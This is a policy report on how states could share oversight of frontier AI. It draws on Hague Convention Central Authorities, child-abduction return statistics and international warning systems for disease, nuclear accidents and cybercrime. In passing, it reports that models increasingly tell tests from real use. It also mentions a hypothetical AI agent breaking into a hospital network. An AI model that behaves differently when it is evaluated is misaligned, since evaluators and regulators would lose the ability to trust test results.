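# International coordination of frontier AI oversight: national bodies, mutual recognition and central authorities

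## Why oversight of frontier AI needs cooperation between states

International coordination of frontier AI oversight is the set of arrangements by which governments share the work of supervising the most capable AI systems. Some are modest, such as an office that passes on urgent warnings, while others, mostly still proposals, would create a new world organisation. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety at a summit in the United Kingdom. By the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the United Nations had convened all 193 of its member states in Geneva for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Most rules that apply to AI developers are still made nationally or, in Europe, by the EU, so it is not obvious why states need to cooperate on oversight.

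### Frontier AI and the states that host it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, from drafting text to writing software. Many newer systems are agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as a web browser.

What counts as frontier AI changes as the technology does. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a survey led from Beijing and Cambridge, defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training computation. That flexibility suits a survey better than a treaty, because a legal text needs terms that officials can apply. Those terms can fail to cover what the law was meant to prevent. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Governance Misspecification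 Problem* gives an example from 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a full circuit, so it would not legally have been in orbit. The Soviets did not agree to a ban that covered it until 1979. AI rules that use training computation as a stand-in for danger risk a similar failure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can now make a model more capable by using more computation when it answers a question, which a threshold on training does not measure.

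Very few organisations can build frontier AI models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs keep growing at the rate seen since 2020, about 3.5 times a year. Most of the builders are private companies, concentrated in the United States and China. Of the models that the research organisation Epoch AI counted as notable in 2024, roughly 64% came from the United States and 24% from China. Computing power is even more concentrated in the United States, which has about three-quarters of the capacity behind the world's leading AI supercomputers, compared with China's roughly 15%, according to The Next Web's (2026) coverage of the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

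A host state, where a frontier developer is based, can give that developer legal orders. Other states can set conditions for their own markets, as the EU does with its AI Act, and a large market gives those conditions weight. But they have no direct way to halt a training run abroad or inspect a model that the developer has not yet offered to anyone. The limit on inspection matters because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they release. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* describes the situation as the "N-2 problem", in which every state except the United States and China depends on one or both of them. It proposes that other states pool enough computing power to make the dependence reversible.

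### What oversight consists of

Oversight of frontier AI has four parts, and information comes first because the other three depend on it. A developer knows what data went into a model, which safety problems turned up during development and how the model did on internal tests. Outsiders mostly learn what the developer chooses to publish. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since it protects trade secrets or keeps a model secure, but a regulator who cannot see the evidence has to trust the developer's conclusions.

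The second part is testing. Evaluators measure what a model can do, including whether it can help with something like a cyberattack, and "red teams" attack it to find weaknesses. The results are less reliable than a pass mark suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that a red team's findings vary with its members, its instructions and the tools it gives the model. Interpreting a result therefore requires knowing who did the testing and what access they had.

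The third part is incident reporting, which collects accounts of near misses and of harm that AI systems have caused, so that others can guard against a repeat. The fourth is the power to delay a release, limit who may use a model, order its withdrawal or fine the company. Without this power to restrict, the other three parts produce only advice. At present, developers largely decide whether their own models are safe enough to release, and Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating that decision before release.

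The World Internet Conference surveyed 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting and the sharing of near misses in six of them, and for risk mitigation and control over deployment in five. The figures come from public documents up to the end of August 2026, and the Conference warns against reading them as a ranking. Since 13 of the 24 are high-income countries, which scored better overall, the share of all states with such arrangements is probably lower.

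### The four-factor test

Cooperation between states is slow and expensive, and some AI problems do not call for it. To help sort the problems, *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines how far four factors give states a reason to act together in each of nine areas of AI policy: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability.

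A state that weighs only its own gains and losses will tend to require less caution from its AI developers than everyone affected would want, because some of the harm falls on people abroad who had no part in the decision, which economists call an externality. Suppose that a model built in California runs inside hospital software in Brazil, and that the developer has missed a flaw. Patients in Brazil bear the risk, but the officials who could have required more testing are in the United States and answer to Americans. Such situations are common. Bengio and colleagues describe a small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlying applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world, so that one fault can appear in many places at once. The case of an OpenAI agent and the Australian Medicare portal also involves a developer in one country and a public service in another.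 *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that such harms are built into the way AI supply chains work, which makes liability rules that stop at a border increasingly inadequate.

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. If one state requires a dangerous-capability test before release and its neighbour does not, a developer can release its model from the neighbouring state, and the stricter state loses both the industry and its ability to examine the model. A government that expects this may weaken its rule before any developer moves. Marwala (2026), in *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, warns that fragmented rules may lead to a two-tier world in which some countries and companies control the technology and the rest follow rules set by others. This is a forecast rather than evidence that firms have already left. Relocating also looks harder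 for frontier developers than for most software companies, because they need a great deal of computing power and little of it lies outside two countries. The stronger concern is probably that a state has less reason to slow its own industry if it believes its rivals will not slow theirs.

Differences in states' capacity to govern AI are easiest to see in testing. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had brought together evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems. Fewer than 40% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's survey have relatively stable arrangements for red teaming and safety auditing. This work depends on specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady funding. A ministry without such a team cannot repeat a test on a new model, so it has to rely on the developer's word or another state's results. Even AI security institutes with the skill to test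 models usually have no power to regulate.

Another reason for cooperation is interoperability, meaning that one country's rules and test results make sense in another's system. *Position* (2026), which argues for shared technical protocols, notes that the same AI system may count as low risk in one jurisdiction and high risk in another, which leads to duplicated assessments. Two laboratories that use different benchmarks and red-team tasks can also reach different conclusions about the same model, and a government reading both reports may be unable to tell whether the model changed or the test did. As one remedy, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a common set of risk categories modelled on the scale that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to grade nuclear events.

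Applying the four factors, Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international handling in five areas:

- oversight of compute providers, the companies that supply computing power
- content provenance, meaning ways to tell where a piece of content came from
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

For data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation, they find the benefits "lower or mixed". The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by one of the partner organisations, concludes that these areas belong at national level or call for less internationalisation, which is a weaker claim than that none of them needs international handling. Chip distribution is a surprising entry, since export controls on chips already apply across borders.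 A state that controls the supply may prefer to decide for itself who gets chips, which would be a reason for a mixed score rather than a low one.

The factors do not affect host states and other states equally. Externalities and missing capacity matter most to countries without a frontier developer, which face risks that they can neither measure nor stop. These two factors matter much less to a host state, which has other reasons to cooperate. It may want assurance that stricter rules will not let a rival take the lead, and its companies would prefer to take one set of tests instead of several. Cooperation therefore mostly needs the consent of host states, although other states have the strongest case for it.

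Cooperation also has drawbacks for everyone. Bengio and colleagues list the loss of national freedom of action, long negotiations between countries with different priorities, and less room for regulators to experiment. The last drawback deserves some weight while nobody is sure which safety measures work.

### Four structures for cooperation

The proposals and existing arrangements mostly come down to four structures, which differ in how much power they need.

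| Structure | What it does | Power it needs | What it leaves to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Sends and receives warnings and requests between states | Authority to exchange messages, some of them confidential | Every decision about how to respond |
| Supervisory authority | Demands information from developers, restricts them or fines them | Legal powers under national or EU law | The content of that law, and how far to help other states |
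| Mutual recognition | Lets one state accept another's tests, audits or approvals instead of repeating them | A legal basis for relying on foreign results, and some means of checking their quality | The choice of which results to accept, and what to allow on the strength of them |
| Central international body | Sets standards, verifies compliance or convenes states | A mandate from its members; for verification, access to sites and records | Usually, enforcement against developers |

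States can combine these. A contact point is little use in an emergency unless someone behind it can act, and mutual recognition requires competent testers on both sides. None of the four is yet routine for AI. In the World Internet Conference's survey, seven of the 24 countries have relatively stable arrangements for notifying others of cross-border risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. Fewer than 30% have such arrangements for mutual recognition of certification together with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development.

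The term "central authority" can mean two different things. Under the Hague conventions, a family of treaties on cross-border family and civil matters, a "Central Authority" is a national office that each state names to handle requests from its counterparts in other states. No higher body directs these offices. In writing on AI, "central" usually refers to a single international organisation. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), for example, weighs the case for centralisation in that sense. A proposal for "central authorities for AI" could therefore mean nearly two hundred national offices or one global agency. In this report, "Central Authority" with capital letters always means the national office.

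A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds its members under international law. A conference of the parties is the regular meeting at which member states review the treaty and make the decisions it allows. A secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares those meetings, keeps the records and passes information between members.

A state that breaks a binding agreement violates international law, even if no court or police force enforces it, whereas one that breaks a non-binding agreement goes back on a political promise and at most damages its reputation. The Bletchley Declaration is non-binding, while the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* lists among the developments of 2024, is binding. Non-binding texts are much quicker to agree, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to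 Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that early progress will rely on them because ratifying a convention is laborious.

An agreement that binds states need not bind companies. A treaty generally places duties on governments, and the host state has to turn them into domestic law or an order before they apply to a developer. In July 2023 the US government relied on voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies, while the EU was preparing an act backed by fines. An informal understanding between two regulators with strong domestic powers could change developers' practices more than a binding treaty that its members carried out through voluntary pledges.

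## How Central Authorities work in cross-border family and civil matters

The Hague conventions are binding treaties, but national offices do nearly all of the daily work under them. States negotiate the conventions at the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation. It dates from 1893, when the Dutch jurist Tobias Asser brought delegates from 13 states to The Hague to resolve problems of civil procedure. It became a permanent organisation in 1955 and now has 93 members, made up of 92 states and the European Union. They have adopted more than 40 conventions and other instruments, on subjects from wills to child support.

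### Agreeing on procedure

Private international law determines which courts hear a private dispute involving more than one country, which law they apply and whether other countries recognise the outcome. Who should win depends mostly on national law. National laws differ, so judges in two countries could reach opposite conclusions about which parent a child should live with. The HCCH's treaties on cooperation between authorities leave those differences in place and set out which state handles a case and how a request is sent from one state to another. The 1965 convention on serving court documents, an extreme example, covers how documents reach the other country but, as the HCCH notes, contains no substantive rules on the service itself.

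A treaty of this kind needs a connecting factor, meaning a fact that ties a case to a place. For children this is usually habitual residence, roughly where the child's life was centred before the dispute. The negotiators of the 1980 convention on child abduction chose not to define the term, which left parents and judges to argue over its meaning. In *Global Report*, their statistical study for the HCCH, Lowe and Stephens (2024) had the reasons for 240 court decisions refusing to return a child. In 46 of them, the court relied at least partly on a finding that the child had not been habitually resident in the state requesting the return.

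The method requires little of a state's domestic law, which probably helps explain how countries with family laws as different as Sweden's and Morocco's can belong to the same convention. The 1980 convention had 103 member states by September 2023.

### A child-abduction case, step by step

HCCH's *Convention on the Civil Aspects of International Child Abduction* (1980) applies when someone, usually a parent, takes a child under 16 to another member state, or keeps the child there, in breach of another person's custody rights. It mainly aims to return the child promptly to the state of habitual residence, whose courts can then decide custody.

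In March 2025 a mother wrongfully took her child from Croatia to Cyprus, according to SigmaLive's *Παράνομη κατακράτηση παιδιού στην Κύπρο* (2026), a Cypriot news report. Both countries belong to the 1980 Hague Child Abduction Convention, so under Article 6 each must designate a Central Authority. Each country chooses which body serves as its authority. Ireland's is in the Department of Justice, and the American one is the State Department's Office of Children's Issues, according to the department's *Annual Report to Congress on International Child Abduction* (2026). Federal states may name several, and Canada has separate authorities for its provinces and territories.

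A parent in the Croatian father's position can apply to the Central Authority at home or in any other member state. The application identifies the child, sets out the grounds for the claim and gives whatever the parent knows about where the child is. The authority that receives the application then forwards it to the Central Authority in the country where it believes the child is. Parents can also apply directly to a court in that country.

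Article 7 requires Central Authorities, either themselves or through others, to try to find the child, prevent further harm and secure a voluntary return or some other friendly settlement. If that fails, they must start court proceedings or help the parent to start them. They also help with legal aid and arrangements for a safe journey home. A Central Authority may reject an application that plainly does not meet the Convention's requirements, and practice varies. Lowe and Stephens found that in 2021 the Spanish authority rejected 21 of the 71 return applications it received, while 46 of the participating authorities rejected none.

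If the parents do not reach an agreement, a court usually decides whether the removal was wrongful. It must leave custody to the courts of the child's home state. If the removal was wrongful and the application reached the court within a year of it, the court must order the child's return unless an exception applies. After a year, the court can also refuse if the child has settled in the new country.

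Article 11 of the Convention requires courts to act quickly. If a court has not decided within six weeks after proceedings start, the applicant or the Central Authority of the state where the child is may ask for a statement of the reasons for the delay. The Convention sets no penalty for missing the six weeks. EU law is stricter for all member states except Denmark. Since August 2022 it has given the first court six weeks and an appeal court another six, unless circumstances are exceptional.

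In the Cypriot case, the Family Court in Nicosia ordered the child's return on 23 December 2025, about nine months after the removal, and gave the mother until 30 December to hand the child over. She had not done so by 1 January. Officials and the father's lawyers had arranged a handover at Larnaca airport for the following morning, but nobody had assured the father that she would come. She had appealed and asked for a suspension of the order, but no court had granted one. Enforcing a return order therefore depends on the police and social services of the state that issued it.

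Article 13 contains the main exceptions. A court may refuse to return a child if the parent left behind was not actually exercising custody rights, or agreed to the move beforehand or accepted it afterwards. It may also refuse if the child objects and is old and mature enough for the court to consider the objection. Courts rely most on Article 13(1)(b), which covers a grave risk that return would expose the child to physical or psychological harm or put the child in an intolerable situation. Article 20 adds a rarely used exception for human rights.

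A 2026 English case illustrates the grave-risk exception. Solicitors Journal's *Re A and B* describes how a mother living in Cyprus told a court there that she was taking her two children to the UK for a Christmas holiday, and gave a €10,000 guarantee that she would bring them back. She later admitted that she had never intended to. When the father applied for the children's return, she alleged that he had abused her and them, which he denied. No court had tested the allegations, and return proceedings are meant to be quick, which leaves little time to test them. The English judge set aside the claim that the children had been sexually abused as unsubstantiated, assumed for the purpose of the decision that the remaining risk was as serious as the mother alleged, and asked whether protective measures could deal with it. The father offered undertakings (formal promises to the court), but a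 Cypriot family-law expert advised that courts in Cyprus neither give nor recognise them, and the judge refused to order the return.

It mattered a great deal whether a promise made in one legal system would hold in the other. Neither her deception nor the Cypriot courts' existing involvement with the family decided the case. The exception does not always succeed. In another English case from 2026, Unit Chambers' *Re MG (A Child)*, the court considered an argument about grave risk and a parent's mental health and still ordered the child's return to Norway.

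### Return rates and the six-week target

Lowe and Stephens asked the Central Authorities about every application made in 2021 and followed the outcomes until 30 June 2023. Of the 101 states then in the Convention, 77 replied, and Lowe and Stephens estimate that these replies cover 95% of applications made through Central Authorities. An earlier chapter, *The value and challenges of statistical studies* (Lowe and Stephens, 2023), describes this series of studies as the only global source of data on how the Convention operates. The 2021 figures remain the latest, and *Global Trends in the Operation of the 1980 Hague Abduction Convention* (Lowe and Stephens, 2025) still used them in December 2025.

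| Year of applications | States replying | Applications ending in return | Average days to a court-ordered return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 39 | 50% | 107 |
| 2003 | 58 | 51% | 125 |
| 2008 | 60 | 46% | 166 |
| 2015 | 76 | 45% | 158 |
| 2021 | 77 | 39% | 197 |

The 39% return rate for 2021 combines voluntary returns (16%) with court-ordered returns (23%). Not all of the other 61% were failures. Courts refused return in 13% of applications, mostly under exceptions the states wrote into the treaty, and in another 6% the parents agreed that the child should stay. Applicants withdrew 10% and stopped pursuing another 8%. The 11% still undecided after at least 18 months are harder to excuse, as are some of the 4% in which the authorities did not find the child or traced the child to another country.

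Applications took an average of 207 days from their arrival at the Central Authority to a final outcome. The six-week target runs only from the start of court proceedings, so it is better compared with the time in court, which averaged 152 days, more than three and a half times the target. That average includes appeals; cases without one ended an average of 115 days after the Central Authority sent them to court, still well over twice the target.

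Central Authorities took an average of 80 days to send a case to court, a stage the six-week target does not cover. Some of that time presumably goes on finding the child and seeking a voluntary return, which the Convention calls for, but the averages varied widely, from 4 days in Austria and 24 in Poland to 156 in both the United States and Russia.

Appeals have become a large part of the delay. They occurred in 42% of the return cases that went to court in 2021, up from 24% in 2008, and a single appeal roughly doubled the time a case took after it was sent to court. About four in five appeals with a known result confirmed the first decision. Grave risk was a reason for 45% of refusals, up from 25% in 2015.

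Lowe and Stephens leave open how much of this is due to the pandemic, since lockdowns disrupted courts in 2021 and could have delayed cases or encouraged parents to settle. But the decline in returns began long before the pandemic, and cases were already slower in 2008 than in 1999. The states that replied also varied between studies, so the table is better evidence of a broad trend than of the change from one study to the next.

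A country's results also depend on the foreign offices and courts it deals with. The Irish Central Authority handled 132 cases in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Parental child abduction cases becoming more common in Ireland, solicitor says* (2026). Children went back to the country they had come from in 33 of 51 incoming cases, but returned to Ireland in only 36 of 81 outgoing cases. Timing may explain part of the gap, since 43 outgoing and 18 incoming cases were open in late January 2026. But Irish officials can press an incoming case forward at home, while in an outgoing case they can mostly only ask the foreign authorities to act.

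### Serving documents and taking evidence

In ordinary civil litigation the Central Authority has a simpler job, which is to make sure that court papers reach a person in another country under HCCH's *Convention on the Service Abroad of Judicial and Extrajudicial Documents* (1965). Suppose a company in one state sues a supplier in another. A court officer or other competent authority in the first state fills in a standard form and sends it, with the papers, to the Central Authority in the second. That office delivers the papers by the method set out in its own law, or by one the applicant requests if local law allows it. It then sends the applicant a certificate stating how, where and when it delivered them, or why it could not.

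The 1965 convention also lets states prevent an authority that never replies from blocking a lawsuit indefinitely. A state may declare that its judges can give judgment without a certificate once at least six months have passed since the request was sent, provided that the applicant made every reasonable effort to get one. Judges can order urgent protective measures at any time.

The state that receives a request has to do more when the request is for evidence. Under HCCH's *Convention on the Taking of Evidence Abroad in Civil or Commercial Matters* (1970), a court sends a "Letter of Request" to the foreign Central Authority, which forwards it to a court that can act on it. The receiving court questions the witness or obtains the document under its own procedure, using the same powers of compulsion as in a domestic case. It follows a special procedure if the requesting court asks for one,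 unless local law or practical difficulties rule it out. Witnesses can rely on the legal privileges of the state where they give evidence. They can also rely on those of the requesting state once the requesting side has specified or confirmed them.

The 1970 convention covers only evidence for court proceedings that are under way or contemplated, so a government cannot use a Letter of Request for general enquiries. Article 23 also lets a state declare that it will not carry out requests for pre-trial discovery of documents, the common-law practice of requiring the parties to a lawsuit to hand over relevant papers before trial.

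Both conventions let a state refuse a request on grounds of national security. Under Article 13 of the 1965 convention, a state may refuse a request that meets the treaty's terms only if it "deems" that compliance would infringe its sovereignty or security. Article 12 of the 1970 convention similarly allows refusal if the state "considers" that its sovereignty or security would be prejudiced, and also if the task is not one for the courts. This wording leaves the judgment to the state that received the request, and neither text names an outside body to review it.

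A state cannot refuse a request merely because it claims exclusive jurisdiction over the subject or because its own law would not allow such a lawsuit, and it must give reasons for any refusal. If the ground for refusing a request for evidence covers only part of the request, the state must still carry out the rest, so a court could answer nine questions and decline the tenth. Governments take up difficulties through diplomatic channels, where a state that has given poor reasons may at least have to defend them.

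### Adoption and the consent of two states

HCCH's *Convention on Protection of Children and Co-operation in Respect of Intercountry Adoption* (1993) gives Central Authorities a much stronger role, since an adoption cannot proceed unless the Central Authorities of both states agree. Each state checks what it is in a position to know. The child's home state establishes that the child is adoptable, that placement within that state has been properly considered, and that those whose consent is required have given it freely and without payment. The receiving state checks that the prospective parents are suitable and that the child may enter and live there permanently.

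Prospective adoptive parents apply to the Central Authority where they live. It sends a report on them to the child's home state, which decides whether the proposed placement is in the child's interests and sends back its own report. Under Article 17 of the 1993 Hague Adoption Convention, the home state may entrust the child to the parents only if the Central Authorities of both states have agreed that the adoption may go ahead.

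Once the competent authority certifies that an adoption followed the Convention, Article 23 requires all the other member states to recognise it by operation of law, with no new proceedings. The certificate records who gave the two agreements and when. A state may refuse recognition only if the adoption is manifestly contrary to its public policy, taking the child's best interests into account. Even a third state that had no part in the decision must normally accept the certificate. This requires a great deal of trust, but it seems workable because the two states most closely involved have already examined the case.

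Private organisations can do much of this work. A state may accredit bodies that show they are competent, work on a non-profit basis and employ qualified staff, and it must supervise their finances and operations. An accredited body can work in another member state only if both states authorise it. Where national law permits, it can also carry out the Central Authority's part in the procedure, including the agreement under Article 17. States can also let other qualified bodies or individuals perform most of these tasks under supervision. A child's home state can declare that it will allow adoptions of its children only where public authorities or accredited bodies do the work.

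If an authority finds that someone has broken the rules, it reports this to its own state's Central Authority, which is responsible for making sure that appropriate measures are taken.

### The secretariat in The Hague

The HCCH's secretariat, the Permanent Bureau, has its headquarters in The Hague and regional offices in Buenos Aires and Hong Kong. It prepares negotiations, trains officials, publishes guides to good practice and maintains databases. It also publishes the contact details of the national authorities, which are important to anyone trying to send a request.

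Much of the work is getting national offices to handle similar requests in similar ways. When the HCCH revised its handbook on the service of documents, the Permanent Bureau sent a draft to the members and their Central Authorities in October 2023, gave them ten weeks to comment and added what it had learnt from monitoring the convention. Government experts also meet in Special Commissions to review how a convention works in practice and recommend improvements. The 1993 convention requires regular meetings of this kind. Lowe and Stephens prepared their figures for a meeting in October 2023 on the child-protection conventions.

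The Permanent Bureau does not inspect Central Authorities, hear appeals from parents or punish states, and it cannot order a national court to hurry. Central Authorities voluntarily supply the figures for its statistics from their own records, and 24 states sent none for 2021. Donations from China, Germany, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and two private organisations helped pay for the study.

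### Failures and remedies

Some failures come from a lack of people or money. The Congressional Research Service's *International Parental Child Abduction (IPCA)*, a briefing for American legislators, lists weak capacity among the reasons states fail to comply. Workloads are uneven and can change quickly. The US authority handled 517 incoming and outgoing applications in 2021, while Monaco's handled none. An office with a case every few years has little chance to gain experience. In the Netherlands, international abduction cases rose from 148 in 2024 to 190 in 2025, according to NL Times' *270 children abducted to or from the Netherlands last year* (2026). Delays can also build up in particular countries. Ecuador received 29 return applications in 2021 and Mexico received 96, of which 25 and 40 respectively were still undecided in mid-2023.

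The United States reviews foreign governments every year under its own law, and by its account some have fallen short for years. The State Department found a pattern of noncompliance in 16 countries for 2023, 14 of them repeats from the previous year. Its *Annual Report on International Child Abduction* cited 15 for 2024, again including 14 repeats. *U.S. intensifies moves against global parental child abduction*, in The Guardian (Nigeria), lists Argentina, Brazil, Ecuador, Honduras, Peru and Romania, among others. The department had also cited all six for 2015.

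These reports need careful reading because they apply American standards, cover countries outside the Convention, such as India, as well as members, and do not measure how quickly Central Authorities work. Poland appears on the list for both 2023 and 2024, although its authority was among the quicker ones at getting cases to court in 2021. The American authority, at 156 days, was among the slowest. A state can have an efficient Central Authority and still fail to return children because its courts are slow or its police do not carry out orders.

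A parent can ask why a court is late, appeal a refusal, or go to court without waiting for a Central Authority. The usual remedy against a state that keeps failing is diplomacy. In 2026 the American embassy in each cited country delivered a demarche, a formal diplomatic message, to notify the government of the citation and urge it to correct the problem, according to the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Specific Actions Taken Against Countries* (2026). The high number of repeat citations suggests that these messages seldom produce quick change, though the list cannot show how those countries would have behaved without them.

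Some critics want sanctions instead. The Congressional Research Service notes that high-level pressure, together with threats to a country's economic or trading benefits, appears to have preceded the resolution of several cases. This doesn't show that the threats worked, and State Department officials have generally defended diplomatic engagement as effective. Only governments that provide such benefits can threaten to withhold them.

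States can also decline treaty relations with a country that joins later. Under the 1993 convention, an existing member has six months to object to a newcomer, and an objection keeps the convention from applying between the two. The 1970 convention is stricter and applies between them only once the existing member has accepted the newcomer. Both procedures let a state review another's institutions before relying on them, but neither provides for another review if those institutions later deteriorate.

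## Contact points for warnings about AI incidents

A contact point is an office that a state identifies to other states as the one that sends and receives its urgent messages. It need not have the power to make decisions, whereas a Central Authority under the Hague conventions is responsible for handling individual cases.

A contact point for warnings about AI incidents, which the press usually calls a hotline, has to get each warning to the people who need it, and this can be harder than setting up the phone line. In January 1995, Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile attack, and officers activated the briefcase from which President Yeltsin could order a nuclear strike. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crews.

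States need to settle in advance who answers at a contact point, whom that office can reach inside its own government, what kind of event triggers a message, how fast the message has to go, and what the receiver may do with it. Getting one of these right does not help much with the others. For example, a state can have a duty officer available at all hours but no rule that obliges anyone to call.

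Warnings are also more urgent than records kept so that others can learn from incidents, for which some scientists have proposed an international registry. A warning usually has to go out before anyone fully understands what happened, while a registry entry can wait for the investigation to finish.

### Three existing warning systems

Governments already run round-the-clock contact points for disease outbreaks, nuclear accidents and cybercrime under international agreements. The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their current form in 2005, bind nearly every country. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident dates from September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime is a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States and Australia have also joined, but China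 has not.

| | Health Regulations | Nuclear accident convention | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | A national focal point, reachable at all times | A national point of contact, available continuously, with a counterpart at the International Atomic Energy Agency | A point of contact available 24 hours a day, with trained staff |
| What triggers a message | An event that may become an international health emergency | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | Usually another state's request for help with an investigation |
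| How fast | Within 24 hours of the state's assessment | "Forthwith" | Immediate assistance |
| What the receiver may do | WHO may inform other states in confidence; states must justify serious travel or trade restrictions | Use the information freely, unless the sender gave it in confidence | Use it within any conditions it accepted from the sender |

All three treaties require a contact point that can be reached at any hour, but they differ in what information it can obtain. Article 4 of the Health Regulations also requires a focal point to collect information from the rest of its government, including hospitals, public health services and border posts. A committee that reviewed the Regulations in 2021, after the first year of the covid-19 pandemic, found that many focal points lacked the authority and resources to collect this information.

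WHO's members responded in 2024 with amendments that also require each state to have a National IHR Authority to coordinate implementation of the Regulations across its government. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and keep the 24-hour deadline. They took effect in September 2025 for states that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025.

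This problem would probably be worse for an AI contact point, because private companies hold most of the information it needs. A ministry office could answer every call promptly and still have nothing to report, unless domestic law required developers to tell it about incidents.

The cybercrime network offers more practical help. Under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, a contact point is expected to give technical advice and help preserve data and gather evidence, either directly or through another office. If a different office handles extradition and legal assistance, the contact point must be able to coordinate with it quickly. These are police functions, though, and the network is meant for cases where there is a crime to investigate.

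### Triggers and deadlines

Annex 2 of the Health Regulations contains the most carefully worked-out trigger of the three. For four diseases (smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype) a state must report even a single case. For other events, officials work through four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
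- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A state must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the questions in Annex 2 is yes. For example, if a hospital finds a cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause, the state must report it before anyone knows whether it passes between people, because it is both serious and unusual. The question about travel and trade is clever because states that keep outbreaks quiet commonly do so for fear of a trade ban, and Annex 2 makes the likelihood of a ban count towards the duty to report.

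The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts only once the state has assessed the event, and Annex 1 gives national authorities up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. A state can therefore take up to three days to notify WHO after the report reaches the capital without breaching either deadline. Any delay by a local office in sending the report makes the warning later still.

Under the nuclear convention, the state where an accident happened must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that may be physically affected. Article 5 lists what the message and its follow-ups should contain, such as the time and place, the likely cause, the features of the release, the weather, and any protective measures. The convention sets no numerical threshold for a release that matters, so the state where the accident happened makes that judgment, even though it has the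 most to lose from reporting. Article 3 permits states to report accidents with nuclear weapons but does not require them to.

Other countries can detect a nuclear accident by measuring radiation, even if nobody notifies them, but they would mostly lack such a check on AI incidents. Two days after the Chernobyl explosion, workers at the Forsmark power station in Sweden detected contamination that had not come from their own plant, and the Soviet Union acknowledged the accident that evening. An AI incident may leave no trace that a foreign government can detect. Even a detectable trace, such as a network intrusion, may look like the work of ordinary criminals or a hostile state.

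The Budapest network mainly serves countries that already know they have a problem. An investigating state can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days while it prepares a formal request for the data. Article 26 of the Budapest Convention also lets a state volunteer information that could help another's investigation but does not require it to, so a country that has not noticed an intrusion depends on another state choosing to tell it.

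Annex 2 looks like the most useful of these models for AI. A physical threshold needs something to measure, and there is no agreed unit for an operator's loss of control over an agent. An AI version might ask whether an event was serious, whether it was unexpected, whether it could affect another country, and whether that country might mistake it for a deliberate attack. As in Annex 2, two yeses might be enough. Officials would still disagree about particular cases, but they would all be using the same questions.

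### What the receiver may do with a warning

A state deciding whether to send a warning will consider how the recipients will respond. In November 2021, for example, South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and the government reported it to WHO. Within days, Britain, the United States and many other countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

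The Health Regulations try to prevent this. Under Article 43, a state that goes beyond WHO's advice and holds up travellers or goods for more than 24 hours must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours of doing so. Governments imposed the bans anyway. Having to explain a measure afterwards does little to deter a government whose voters are frightened.

Warnings about AI incidents are even more open to misuse by the receiver than warnings about disease outbreaks. News of an outbreak does not help anyone cause one, but a message explaining that an AI agent got into a hospital network may describe a weakness that the receiver could exploit, in that hospital or in others running the same software. The receiver could also leak the warning or use it as grounds for banning the developer's products.

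Under the Budapest Convention, a state that volunteers information can first ask the receiver to keep it confidential or to use it only on certain conditions. A receiver that cannot comply must say so, and the sender then decides whether to share the information anyway. A receiver that accepts the information on those terms is bound by them. This procedure seems workable for technical details that can wait a few hours, but it would be a poor way to handle the initial alert, which should contain little enough that nobody needs to negotiate over it.

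### Late warnings and their causes

The 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, shows how a warning can fail before it reaches the contact point. The earliest known cases appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. WHO received the first official report, of 305 cases and five deaths, from China's health ministry on 11 February 2003. The outbreak eventually made more than 8,000 people ill worldwide and killed nearly 800.

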